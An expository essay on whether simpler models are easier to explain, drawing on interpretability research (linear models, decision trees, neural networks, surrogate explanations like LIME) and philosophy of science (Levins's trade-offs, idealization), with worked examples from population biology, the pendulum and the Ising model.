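# Whether a simpler model is easier to explain

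## What "simple", "explainable" and "faithful" mean for a model

A model is anything that represents a system or computes an output from inputs. Examples include the equation for a swinging pendulum, a hospital's risk score and the neural network behind a chatbot. People who build models often prefer simple ones, with few parts or a restricted form, and a common reason is that they want models they can explain. The basic argument is that simple models are more explainable than complex ones because mathematicians and statisticians have well-defined methods for analysing simple structures, and anyone with a simple model can use those methods to find out why it behaves as it does.

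The claim that a simpler model is easier to explain may well be right for some models and some questions, but it is hard to judge because it doesn't specify what is being explained. An engineer who replaces a detailed simulation of a bridge with a single equation might want to explain the equation, the simulation or the bridge. The target is whichever of these the engineer wants to explain. A target is explainable if somebody can find correct answers to questions about why it behaves as it does, and if people can understand those answers. Known methods of analysis help with finding answers, but people may still not understand them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that machine learning researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word.

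### Four kinds of model

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant, β: f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ. The weights and the constant are the model's parameters, which a fitting procedure sets from data. A model of rents might start from 300 euros, add 12 for every square metre and take off 20 for every kilometre from the city centre. One more square metre then adds 12 euros to the predicted rent of any flat. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) points out that whoever knows how a linear model behaves at one point therefore knows how it behaves everywhere.

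A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. For example, the first question might be whether a flat is larger than 60 square metres and, if it is, the next might be whether it is within two kilometres of the centre. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds one fixed prediction. The usual fitting procedure tries every possible split of every input, keeps the one that leaves the smallest error, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. Afterwards it cuts back branches that add too little accuracy for their size. The prediction in one leaf gives no information about the prediction in the next, so a reader has to start from the whole pattern of branches and work down.

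A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Without this nonlinear step, the whole network would be equivalent to a single linear model. Training starts from arbitrary weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce the error on a set of examples. It is rarely possible to say what a single weight means.

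The transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It cuts a text into short pieces and holds a list of numbers for each position. Every layer has two steps. An attention step brings in information from other positions, in proportions that the network computes from the text. A feedforward step, which is a small ordinary network, then transforms the list at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing list. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) takes apart a language model with four such layers and 67 million parameters, which it calls small.

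### Measures of simplicity

Philosophers have long distinguished two kinds of simplicity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry calls elegance and parsimony. Elegance concerns how few and how concise a theory's basic principles are, while parsimony concerns how many kinds of things the theory postulates. We can also judge a computational model's simplicity by its number of inputs, its number of parameters, its sparsity (having most weights equal to zero), or the length in bits of its shortest description. Another measure is the model's form. A linear model is simple in form however many inputs it has, because it rules out both curves and interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

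These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Take 1,000 measurements, each rounded to 8 bits. A straight line through them has two parameters. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, constructed a formula with only one:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x is the measurement's index (counting from 0), τ is the number of bits of precision, and α is the single parameter. With a suitable α, the formula reproduces all 1,000 measurements to any desired precision, which a straight line can almost never do.

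Boué first builds a plainer version of the trick, which is easier to see. It writes the measurements in binary and joins them as the digits of one number. For example, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 are 11, 01 and 10 in two-bit binary, which together give α = 0.110110, or 0.84375 in decimal. The first two digits after the point hold 0.75. Multiplying α by four and dropping the whole-number part shifts the digits two places to the left and leaves 0.0110, so the first two digits now hold 0.25. Repeating this step brings up 0.5. The sine formula does the same thing with a smooth function.

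For 1,000 measurements of 8 bits, α needs about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits. Boué's formula has one parameter and the line has two, so the formula is simpler by parameter count. The line is far simpler by description length, since its two numbers take 128 bits at ordinary computer precision, and it is also simpler in form. Both models have one input, so they are equally sparse. Boué concludes that α stores the data without compressing them or learning anything from them, so nobody should expect the formula to predict measurement 1,001. The case is also a problem for the plain argument, because a reader can know exactly how the formula works and still have no idea why the measurements came out as they did.

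Measures of simplicity also disagree in less contrived cases, which are easy to find. Suppose one linear model has 10,000 inputs but only five non-zero weights, and another has 30 inputs and uses them all. The first model is bigger if we count inputs but smaller if we count non-zero weights. Räz similarly notes that we can ignore any input that appears in none of a tree's questions, so a small tree may stay easy to grasp even when the dataset has many columns.

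Description length can settle such cases only once somebody has chosen a language for the description. *Beyond linear regression* (2022), a paper for cognitive neuroscientists, counts it as an advantage that the measure takes account of correlations between parameters and gives sparse models short descriptions. But Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that for any encoding that makes a model short, there is another that makes it long, so whether a model is simple depends on the encoding. They say the same of counting parameters, since choosing a set of parameters is already choosing an encoding. Their example is the family of curves sin αx, which has only one parameter. For any number of points, there is a set of that many points that the family can divide into two groups in every possible way.

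The measure in that example is capacity, the flexibility of a whole family of models. Capacity has a proven link to how reliably a fitted model's error on old data indicates its error on new data. But a low-capacity family can consist entirely of complicated models, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013) describes capacity as useful for hypotheses about prediction but a poor criterion for interpretability, and the number of nodes in a tree or rules in a rule list as a reasonable measure of both complexity and interpretability.

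The same problem arises for explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists three ways to measure how simple an explanation is: the number of entities in it, its length in bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates it). The three may rank explanations differently. Counting entities looks like the weakest, because a hugely complicated object counts as one entity, much as Boué's α counts as one parameter. How to measure simplicity in neural networks is still an open question. Bushnaq and colleagues designed their method to break a network into simple parts, but they acknowledge that they have no principled, general measure of how simple a part's computation is, so they use proxies.

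### Understanding a model, and understanding the world with it

Simulatability is one of three notions of transparency that Lipton distinguishes. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in reasonable time. Of the three notions, this is the closest to small size, which can refer to the whole model or to the work one prediction takes. In a tree, the first can grow much faster than the second. A full tree with twenty levels of questions has more than a million leaves, but each prediction needs only twenty comparisons, so a person could follow any single prediction without grasping the whole tree. Size can also matter more than the type of model, since Lipton allows that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep enough tree.

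Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that someone can put into words. A decision tree branch for patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150 meets this requirement. Even a linear model with four inputs is not decomposable if those inputs are anonymous codes or heavily processed.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on a dataset they haven't seen, but Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. The phrase "known methods" fits this notion of transparency best, but it is also the notion least related to individual outputs. Someone could fully understand the procedure used to fit a model with 10,000 weights and still be unable to say why one applicant got a loan and another did not.

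Räz also distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something about the world, and this distinction applies whichever notion one picks. Someone who knows that the rent model adds 12 euros per square metre understands something about the model. The simplicity of the equation does not show whether landlords really charge for space or whether larger flats in the data just happen to be newer, which is a question about the housing market.

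Räz considers only how well people can grasp the function that a model computes, for example by changing an input and watching the output, or by drawing a graph. He leaves out how that function relates to the world. Even this narrow kind of understanding does not fall on a single scale. It gets harder with more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves, and more complicated interactions between inputs. These four factors trade off against one another. A small decision tree can contain interactions among several inputs and still be easy to follow, because the interactions are a chain of yes-or-no decisions.

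To Lipton, this variety suggested that "interpretable" was ill-defined. Räz disagrees and compares interpretability to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods but one can check whether each proof works. The analogy seems right for a given small model of a familiar type. It helps less in comparing a tree with a linear model, or either with a network, and the claim that simpler models are more explainable requires such comparisons.

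### Simple models and stand-ins

Some models are simple from the start, and people use them directly, as when a clinic scores its patients with a five-line table. Other simple models are stand-ins, also called surrogates or proxies, which people build to study in place of a complex model that already exists. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts and hospitals should use models that people can interpret from the start, and should stop trying to explain an opaque model with a second one.

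Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish two kinds of error. A model may fit the data badly, which is a failure of predictive accuracy, or an account of the model may misdescribe what it has learned, which is a failure of descriptive accuracy. When people read a simple model directly, descriptive accuracy is usually high, and the main danger is that the model fits the world poorly. A stand-in for a complex model carries both risks. It can misrepresent the complex model, and even a perfect copy will repeat the complex model's errors about the world.

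An explanation is faithful if it matches how the target produces its behaviour, which is a stronger requirement than matching its outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, calls producing the same outputs "behavioural faithfulness" and following the same steps "explanatory faithfulness".

Rudin illustrates the gap with an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race, a stand-in that does use race could reproduce most of the predictions, but it would "explain" them by a factor that the original model does not use. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS, a proprietary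 risk score widely used in the US justice system, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and Rudin thinks it entirely possible that it does not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme case of the same point. Suppose someone invents a separate component for every example in a network's training data, and chooses each component so that it gives the network's exact output on its own example. The collection reproduces every output on the training data, and someone could build it without looking inside the network. It is a giant lookup table that will not work on new inputs and contains no information about how the network computes its outputs.

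Rudin goes further and argues that no explanation of an opaque model can be completely faithful, since a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. This is probably too strong an objection to stand-ins in general. An explanation can leave out detail without getting anything important wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues accept a description that omits the barely active parts of a network, because it is much shorter and keeps its predictive power in almost all the cases they care about. It is harder to dismiss Rudin's other worry, that a stand-in that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. Someone who can run both models will notice where their outputs differ, but comparing outputs won't reveal cases where the outputs agree and the reasons differ, as in the race example.

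Asking people whether an explanation convinces them doesn't show whether it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls the quality of being convincing "plausibility", distinguishes it from faithfulness, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A short, tidy stand-in for a model is probably easier to believe than a long, messy one, whether or not it is faithful.

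Evidence about simple models therefore has to cover three questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others. Can anyone analyse the model and get correct answers about it? Do people understand it when tested? Does what they learn hold for the target, which may be the simple model itself, a more complex model or some part of the world?

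## The argument for simplifying, and whether a false model can explain

### Why not model everything

A lake or a forest contains many species, and the individuals of each species differ in age, genes and physical condition. In principle, a biologist could write equations for all of it. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, called this the naive, brute force approach and thought it would take perhaps 100 simultaneous differential equations with time lags and hundreds of parameters.

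Levins expected it to fail for three reasons. Biologists could not measure all the parameters, many of which would take a lifetime each. Nobody could solve the equations on paper or with even a good computer. And even if somebody did, the solution would be an enormous algebraic expression with "no meaning for us".

Computers have improved greatly since 1966, but Walmsley (2020) argues that all three problems still affect the most advanced climate models. These models need data that nobody can get, they strain the available computing power, and the people who build them cannot understand them. Faster computers help solve the equations, but they don't make the solutions meaningful to a reader. A simulation that tracked every leaf in a forest would probably need as much study as the forest itself.

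This last difficulty is known as Bonini's paradox, after Charles Bonini, a business professor at Stanford. John Dutton and William Starbuck wrote in 1971 that a model of a complex system becomes less understandable as it becomes more complete. The paradox concerns only how well people understand a model, so the more complete model may still predict better.

### The argument in steps

Together with the appeal to known methods of analysis, Levins's reasons give an argument for simplifying:

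1. People cannot explain a complex target by studying a complete model of it, because they cannot measure its parameters, solve its equations or make sense of the solutions.
2. A simple model of the target has few parts or a restricted form, so known methods give correct answers about why the model behaves as it does.
3. People can understand those answers.
4. Whatever explains the simple model's behaviour also explains the corresponding behaviour of the target.
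5. Therefore, people can explain the target by studying the simple model.

Without step 4, the transfer step, the argument shows at most that people can explain the simple model. That is enough for a patient who asks why a five-line scoring table put her in the high-risk group, because the table is what she wants explained. Someone who wants to explain a lake also needs step 4. Mathematical work on the simple model alone cannot justify that step, because solving the equations more thoroughly only reveals more about the equations.

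Sometimes the transfer step is easy to justify. J. B. S. Haldane, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, the founders of population genetics, assumed a constant environment in their models, although they knew that environments change. Levins defends them because they were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change. Suppose a gene variant gives its carriers an advantage that fluctuates between 0.1% and 1% per generation. In the simplest model of selection, a constant advantage of 1% takes the variant from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations, and a constant advantage of 0.1% takes about 9,200. A fluctuating advantage must give a time between the two, so the conclusion that weak selection can change a population holds even though the assumption of a constant environment is false.

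The same assumption makes the model unsuitable for other questions. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) describes how biologists later asked whether a variable environment could itself make a population lose genetic variety. A model with a constant environment cannot answer that, so they represented selection as random noise and found that a variable environment could have this effect. Random noise was useless for asking whether responding to selection makes a population fitter, because a population can only track an environment whose present state carries over into the next generation. So whether the transfer step holds for a model may depend on the question being asked.

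### Trade-offs and "independent lies"

Levins wanted models to be general, realistic and precise, but argued that no manageable model could maximize all three, so modellers had to choose what to give up. Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They kept only the parameters that affect one organism in the short term, measured them fairly accurately, and computed predictions for that organism in particular situations. Physicists who had moved into ecology gave up realism. They wrote predator-prey equations that left out time lags and the effect of a species' density on its own growth, and hoped that many of the errors would cancel out.

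Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They assumed only the direction in which a curve slopes or bends, so their conclusions were also imprecise. For example, they concluded that one type of species differs from another in a certain direction.

Known methods of analysis work best on equations like the physicists'. But when an exact result comes from an unrealistic equation, it is also most doubtful whether it applies to real biology, because it may come only from the simplification. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, and trusting only the results they have in common. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He called such a result a robust theorem.

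His example is that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they can live in a wide range of conditions. One of his models gives a species a fixed total fitness to divide among environments. Suppose the total is 1, and conditions are wet 60% of the time and dry 40% of the time. If each individual meets both conditions in many small patches, the population's growth depends on the average, 0.6W₁ + 0.4W₂, where W₁ is fitness in wet conditions and W₂ is fitness in dry. The average is highest, at 0.6, when all the fitness goes to wet conditions. But if whole generations are either wet or dry, growth multiplies across generations and depends on W₁^0.6 × W₂^0.4. This is zero for a species that can live only in wet conditions, because it dies out in the first dry generation. It is highest, at about 0.51, when fitness is 0.6 in wet conditions and 0.4 in dry.

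Another of Levins's models gives every type of individual a tolerance curve of the same shape, but with its peak in a different place. His third adds a single gene with two variants. All three models support the conclusion that uncertainty broadens niches, while a varied but predictable environment favours specialists.

Levins contrasts this with a fragile theorem, that species with a high intrinsic rate of increase have smaller average populations. According to him, it can be derived from the logistic equation:

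dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Here x is the size of the population, r is its intrinsic rate of increase, and K is the carrying capacity, the level at which the environment is full. Egbert Leigh had shown in 1965 that the result also holds for a system of many predators and prey with no K in it. Two quite different models therefore agreed, but Levins traced both results to the same feature of the mathematics. A high r speeds up both the growth of a population below its limit and the crash of a population above it. Nobody intended the second effect when defining r, and whether it occurs in a real species depends on how that species uses its resources.

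Levins adds that one extra term can reverse the result. Suppose outside predators remove a fixed proportion p of the population per unit of time, which puts −px on the right-hand side. The population stops changing when growth balances losses:

r(K − x)/K = p, so x = K(1 − p/r)

With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, a species with r = 0.2 settles at 500 and a faster-growing species with r = 0.5 settles at 800. Without predators, both would settle at 1,000. This calculation treats K as constant, so it gives only the direction of predation's effect, not the average population in a changing environment. Levins concluded that the theorem was interesting but that nobody could assert it as a biological fact.

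The fragile theorem also shows a limit of his remedy. The agreement between the logistic equation and Leigh's system was poor evidence because they shared the assumption that produced the result. Agreement between models supports a conclusion only if the models differ in the parts that might produce it, and modellers may not know which parts those are.

### The critics, and what the trade-off depends on

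Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, attacked both the trade-off and the remedy. They offered formal definitions, which Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, quotes. One model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect. A model is precise if it gives point predictions. Orzack and Sober argued that, on these definitions, a modeller can sometimes improve all three at once. They compared two equations for a population N:

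dN/dt = rN

dN/dt = rN + αN²

The second equation adds an effect of crowding, α. The first equation is the special case α = 0, so the second covers every system the first does, and others. It also includes an additional cause, and its predictions are equally exact once its parameters have values.

Levins replied that he had never denied this. A poor model can improve in every respect at once, but his claim was about the best models available, which can improve in one respect only by getting worse in another. He also denied that zero is just another value of α, pointing out that the absence of predators is not a special kind of predation. The population grows without limit when α = 0, but with any negative α, however small, it settles at −r/α, which is 1,000 if r = 0.2 and α = −0.0002. A biologist who adds crowding to a model has to look for it, think about it and perhaps exclude it by experiment.

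He also argued that extra detail can make a model less realistic. Plants need nutrients, and a model can have a single variable for them. If a modeller replaces that variable with zinc and magnesium, the model is more specific, but it now implies that nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium matter less.

Odenbaugh (2003) argues in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* that Orzack and Sober answered a claim Levins had not made. They examined the formal properties of models, whereas Levins was writing about how people with limited abilities build models of complex systems. Odenbaugh's reading seems right, since all three of Levins's objections to the brute force approach concern what people can measure, compute or understand. This reading also makes the case for simplifying less permanent, because better instruments and computers can change what is feasible.

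The criticism of the remedy is harder to answer. Orzack and Sober argued that if every model in a set is false, a result does not become true because all of them imply it. If nobody knows whether any of the models is true, their agreement does not prove the result either.

Levins answered by dividing each model into a shared core C and a variable part V. Suppose C implies a result R when combined with V₁, with V₂, and so on. If the variable parts cover every possibility, C alone implies R. In practice they rarely do, so confidence that R follows from C should grow with the range of alternatives modellers have tried. Levins agreed that observation still has to support C.

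This supports the logic of the remedy but limits what it can do. Agreement can show that a result doesn't depend on a particular simplification, which is part of the transfer step, but not that the core is true of the lake. The philosopher Anya Plutynski defends a middle position, that this kind of analysis in evolutionary genetics is "if not confirmation, then something near enough". That may be fair when the alternatives cover a wide range, but it is too generous for a case like the fragile theorem.

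Rice adds that a trade-off makes the transfer step hard to check. Modellers want parameters they can compare with experiments and models that apply to many systems, but achieving one tends to make the other harder. In Rice's example of models close to experiment, Kenneth Wilson ran eight experiments on a beetle that lays its eggs on seeds, to find out which models best predicted how many eggs it lays at a time. The measurements tied the models closely to one beetle population and made them hard to apply to anything else.

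At the other extreme, Fisher measured fitness by a trait's rate of increase or decrease per head. This definition applies to any evolving population, but Fisher admitted that biologists would always lack the data to calculate the genetic changes actually under way in one. Rice presents this trade-off as a tendency with exceptions. Where it holds, a simple and very general model may be the easiest to analyse but the hardest to test.

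### When a false assumption is harmless

An idealization is a deliberately false assumption that keeps a model manageable. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules had no size and did not attract one another. Physicists and engineers routinely rely on it.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms spread much further. RIVM later removed the 5-kilometre limit because it led the model to attribute too much of the pollution to farms. Suppose a road and a farm each deposit 10 tonnes of nitrogen on a heath 20 kilometres away. The road is responsible for half of the pollution there, but a model with the limit would attribute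 all of it to the farm. As Sullivan points out, both the gas law and the nitrogen model contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone cannot distinguish a good idealization from a bad one.

The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks an idealization is harmless if it concerns something that made no difference to what one wants to explain. For example, one can derive Boyle's law, that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, by assuming that the molecules never collide. They do collide, but the law would hold either way, and for Strevens the assumption is a way to tell readers that collisions don't matter here. His criterion sorts the examples correctly. Fluctuations in a weak selective advantage make no difference to whether selection can change a population, but long-range pollution from roads makes a large difference to how much of the pollution comes from farms.

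But scientists often build a simple model to find out what makes a difference, and they cannot use Strevens's condition to justify the model until they know the answer. Someone with only the logistic equation could not tell that outside predators can reverse the relation between growth rate and population size.

Angela Potochnik, another philosopher of science, argues that the world contains more causal influences than anyone can follow, so scientists leave out many of them, including some that matter, to make one causal pattern visible. A logistic model without predators can make it clear how crowding slows growth, even in a species that predators eat. This describes the practice of Levins and his colleagues better than Strevens's condition does, because they knew they were ignoring important influences. But human limits only explain why people need to simplify, not whether the pattern in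 a particular model exists in the target. In the fragile theorem, the pattern that a high r speeds up crashes is in the equation but may not be in the animals.

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice ask for more than shared features. They think a highly idealized model explains only if somebody can also show why the details it leaves out don't matter. The clearest examples come from physics. Very different fluids behave the same way near the critical point, where the distinction between liquid and gas disappears. Physicists can show why with renormalization, a method that repeatedly averages over small-scale detail and tracks what is left. In his 2025 paper, Rice also reports Batterman's work on quantities at a scale between single particles and the whole material. These quantities are stable enough to measure by scattering X-rays or neutrons, and physicists can learn a lot about the material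 from them without knowing its smallest parts in detail.

An argument of this kind shows directly that the simple model's result carries over to the complicated systems, so of the three positions it sets the most convincing standard of evidence. It also takes the most work, because it has to cover the complicated systems as well as the simple model. It doesn't always require advanced physics, though. The calculation about weak selection is a small example, because it covers every fluctuation between 0.1% and 1%. Levins's comparison of several models is a substitute that takes less work. Modellers vary some of the details and check whether the result survives, without proving in general that it must.

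### Whether complexity takes explanations away

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but does not stop it from being an explanation. They therefore reject the assumption, used so far in this report, that complex systems are hard to explain.

They go through four philosophical accounts of explanation. On the oldest, explaining an event means deducing it from a set of facts and at least one law. For example, a steel ball moves across a table because someone has brought a magnet near it and magnets attract ferrous metals. A physicist could replace that law with detailed laws of magnetic force and motion, and add the initial distance and the friction. The deduction would be longer and less pleasant to read, but it would still be a deduction.

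Erasmus and colleagues say the same of explanations that use statistical laws, causal processes, or mechanisms made of parts and their activities. In a statistical explanation, new facts may lower the probability of the event and make the explanation less successful, but it remains the same type of explanation. Their general claim, which they call the indefeasibility thesis, is that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon less explainable.

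Erasmus and colleagues apply the thesis to a neural network with 18 layers that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in a hospital trial its classifications matched expert assessments 90% of the time. To explain one classification by deduction, somebody would list every relevant weight, connection and input value, add the rule that the network assigns the most probable category, and derive the result. Erasmus and colleagues count this as an explanation even if nobody can understand it. They use "interpretation" to mean turning it into an explanation that people understand better.

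Some of this disagreement is about words. If "explainable" means that people can both find the answers and understand them, the list of weights does not make the network explainable. But the paper is right that people can find the answers without understanding them. The developers of a neural network have every weight and can run the network as often as they like, whereas nobody has the complete equations for a lake. So of Levins's three reasons for simplifying, only the last, that the full answer would mean nothing to us, clearly applies to a network. The complete description also gives people something to check a simpler account against, which ecologists lack.

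Some philosophers, including Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, hold that an account of explanation must consider the audience. Others add that an explanation succeeds only if it gives that audience understanding. Erasmus and colleagues reply that, on most current theories, understanding something requires first having an explanation and then meeting some further condition. A person can therefore have an explanation without yet understanding it, as students often do.

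They admit that their thesis allows many bad explanations. On the deductive account, for example, an explanation of why a pinch of salt dissolved gets worse but still counts if someone adds the irrelevant claim that the salt was hexed.

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts the indefeasibility thesis for all four accounts but objects that the argument for it omits a fifth, the unificationist account. On this account, an explanation works by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Complexity counts against an explanation, because one that needs a long list of special premises for each case unifies very little. A list of weights for one mammogram therefore does badly, and so would a separate simple model for every mammogram. Whether the indefeasibility thesis holds thus depends on which theory of explanation one accepts.

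### Stand-ins as idealizations

If scientists can learn about gases from a false model of gases, perhaps people can learn about a neural network from a false model of the network. Fleisher (2022) defends this view in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. His main example is LIME, a widely used method that builds a simple model to approximate a complex one near a single decision. To explain a refused loan application, LIME makes many copies of the application with different salaries or debts and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the real application most heavily. The linear model's weights indicate which features mattered most. In one case, LIME showed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures.

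Fleisher sets out the main argument against such methods. The stand-in computes a different function from the original model, and its outputs do not perfectly match the original's. A stand-in with both defects probably gives no significant understanding of the original, so these methods offer rationalizations rather than explanations. Boris Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call the result "ersatz understanding" because it leaves people with the false impression that they understand the model. Rudin makes this type of objection to stand-ins.

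Fleisher accepts that stand-ins work differently from the original models and match them imperfectly, but he argues that they can still give significant understanding. Idealized scientific models have the same two defects, and philosophers widely agree that people gain understanding from them. On his account, which draws mainly on Potochnik, a person understands why something happened if they accept information about the relevant causal patterns and can use it. LIME arguably provides such information, since altering an input and rerunning the original model is a small experiment on that model. But this information covers only how inputs affect outputs, not the steps the network took in between, so a stand-in of this kind could satisfy Fleisher's account without being faithful in the stronger sense.

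The analogy with science refutes the claim that no false model can give understanding, but it does not show that LIME's linear models resemble the ideal gas law more than the Dutch nitrogen model. Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that scientific models have never had to be strictly true, but the contrast between the gas law and the nitrogen model means that each idealization needs its own justification. The falsehoods also arise differently. RIVM's modellers knew that they had cut off road pollution at 5 kilometres, so others could identify the assumption and object to it. LIME fits a straight line to whatever the network does near one input, and the user may not know which curves or interactions the line leaves out. Fleisher notes that LIME indicates when it cannot find a reasonably accurate stand-in, which helps, but a stand-in can still closely match the network's outputs for different reasons.

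Methods for explaining AI systems also tend to disagree, which Fleisher (2023), in *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, calls one of their biggest problems. Disagreement is not always a serious problem, since scientists often use several incompatible models of the same thing for different purposes. But if two methods answer the same question about the same loan, and one attributes the refusal to income and the other to debt, neither answer is robust by Levins's test. Agreement would be better evidence, unless the methods shared a flaw, as the logistic equation and Leigh's system did.

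How much falsehood is tolerable also depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher looking for errors in an image classifier can get ideas from a rough stand-in and then test them. But Fleisher holds that if a bank tells a refused applicant her income was too low, income must actually have driven the decision, because otherwise the bank has not given her the explanation it owes her. To check, someone has to change the income on her application and rerun the bank's own model to see whether the decision changes.

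## Scientific models that lost the behaviour they were meant to capture

Physics and biology are good places to test whether an explanation of a simple model transfers to a fuller one, because scientists can sometimes solve or simulate the fuller model and compare the two. In several well-known cases, the analysis of the simple model was correct, but the simple model had lost a behaviour of the fuller model or gained one that the fuller model lacks.

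### The pendulum

Gravity pulls a pendulum back towards its lowest point with a force proportional to the sine of its angle θ from the vertical. For a weight on a light, rigid rod of length l, without friction, the equation of motion is

d²θ/dt² = −(g/l) sin θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The sine makes this equation awkward to solve. But when θ is small and measured in radians, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and replacing one with the other gives a linear equation with an exact, elementary solution. The pendulum swings back and forth with a period of T₀ = 2π√(l/g), which is about 2.01 seconds for a one-metre rod. This formula, which goes back to Christiaan Huygens, does not contain the size of the swing, so a wide swing should take exactly as long as a narrow one.

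Wide swings take longer than narrow ones. At 90 degrees θ is 1.57 but its sine is only 1, so the linear equation overstates the pull by 57%. *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum* (2007) gives the true period of a pendulum that swings 90 degrees to each side as 1.180341 T₀, 18% longer than the formula gives. At 179 degrees the true period is about 3.9 times T₀, and it grows without limit as the starting point approaches the top. Small errors can matter too. *The AGM Simple Pendulum* (2012) describes a grandfather clock whose pendulum swings 5 degrees to each side. If the owner used Huygens's formula to set the pendulum's length, the clock would lose between four and eight minutes a week.

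The linear equation also loses full rotation. Suppose a one-metre pendulum starts from its lowest point at 7 metres per second. It will go round in full circles, because any starting speed above about 6.3 metres per second carries it over the top. The linear equation predicts that it will rise to 128 degrees and swing back, because the pull in that equation keeps growing with the angle, whereas the real pull weakens beyond 90 degrees and disappears at the top. Choosing a smaller value for g/l could correct the period of any particular swing, but no value will make the linear equation predict rotation.

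### Magnets

Iron suddenly loses its magnetism when it gets hot enough, a change called a phase transition. In 1920 Wilhelm Lenz proposed a simple model of this transition, now called the Ising model after his student Ernst Ising, who solved the one-dimensional case. Each site on a grid has a spin σ of +1 (up) or −1 (down). Two neighbouring spins contribute −J to the energy if they are equal and +J if they differ. Neighbouring spins therefore tend to be equal at low temperatures and become random as the temperature rises. The magnetization m is the average spin.

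An exact solution has to take account of every arrangement of the spins, and even 100 spins have more than 10³⁰ arrangements. Mean-field theory avoids this by treating each spin as the average m plus a deviation. The product of two neighbouring spins is then

σᵢσⱼ = m² + m(σᵢ − m) + m(σⱼ − m) + (σᵢ − m)(σⱼ − m)

The theory drops the last term, which multiplies the two deviations. What remains is a set of independent spins, each in a constant field of strength zJm, where z is the number of neighbours. At temperature T, such a spin points up or down with probabilities in the ratio e^(zJm/kT) to e^(−zJm/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The average spin is therefore tanh(zJm/kT). This has to equal the m that the calculation started with:

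m = tanh(zJm/kT)

One solution is always m = 0, which means no magnetism. For small m, the right-hand side is approximately (zJ/kT)m. If zJ/kT is greater than 1, the curve starts above the line m and later flattens, so it must cross the line again at some positive m. The theory therefore predicts magnetism at every temperature below zJ/k.

In a chain, each spin has two neighbours, so mean-field theory predicts a transition at 2J/k. At half that temperature, the equation gives m = 0.96, an almost fully magnetized chain. But Ising's exact solution has no magnetization at any temperature above zero, because reversing every spin to the right of a link breaks only that link and so takes the same energy, 2J, however many spins are reversed. At a temperature of J/k, about 12% of links are broken, which divides the chain into runs of about eight spins, alternately up and down, that cancel out. The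 runs exist because a spin tends to align with its actual neighbours rather than with the average of the whole chain, and mean-field theory drops the term that describes this.

Square grids do have a transition, because reversing a large block of spins breaks every link along its edge. Each spin has four neighbours, so mean-field theory predicts a transition temperature of 4J/k. The exact value, which *A model project for reproducible papers* (2014) uses as a benchmark for simulations, is 2J/(k ln(1 + √2)), or about 2.27J/k. Mean-field theory correctly predicts a transition here, but at a temperature 76% too high.

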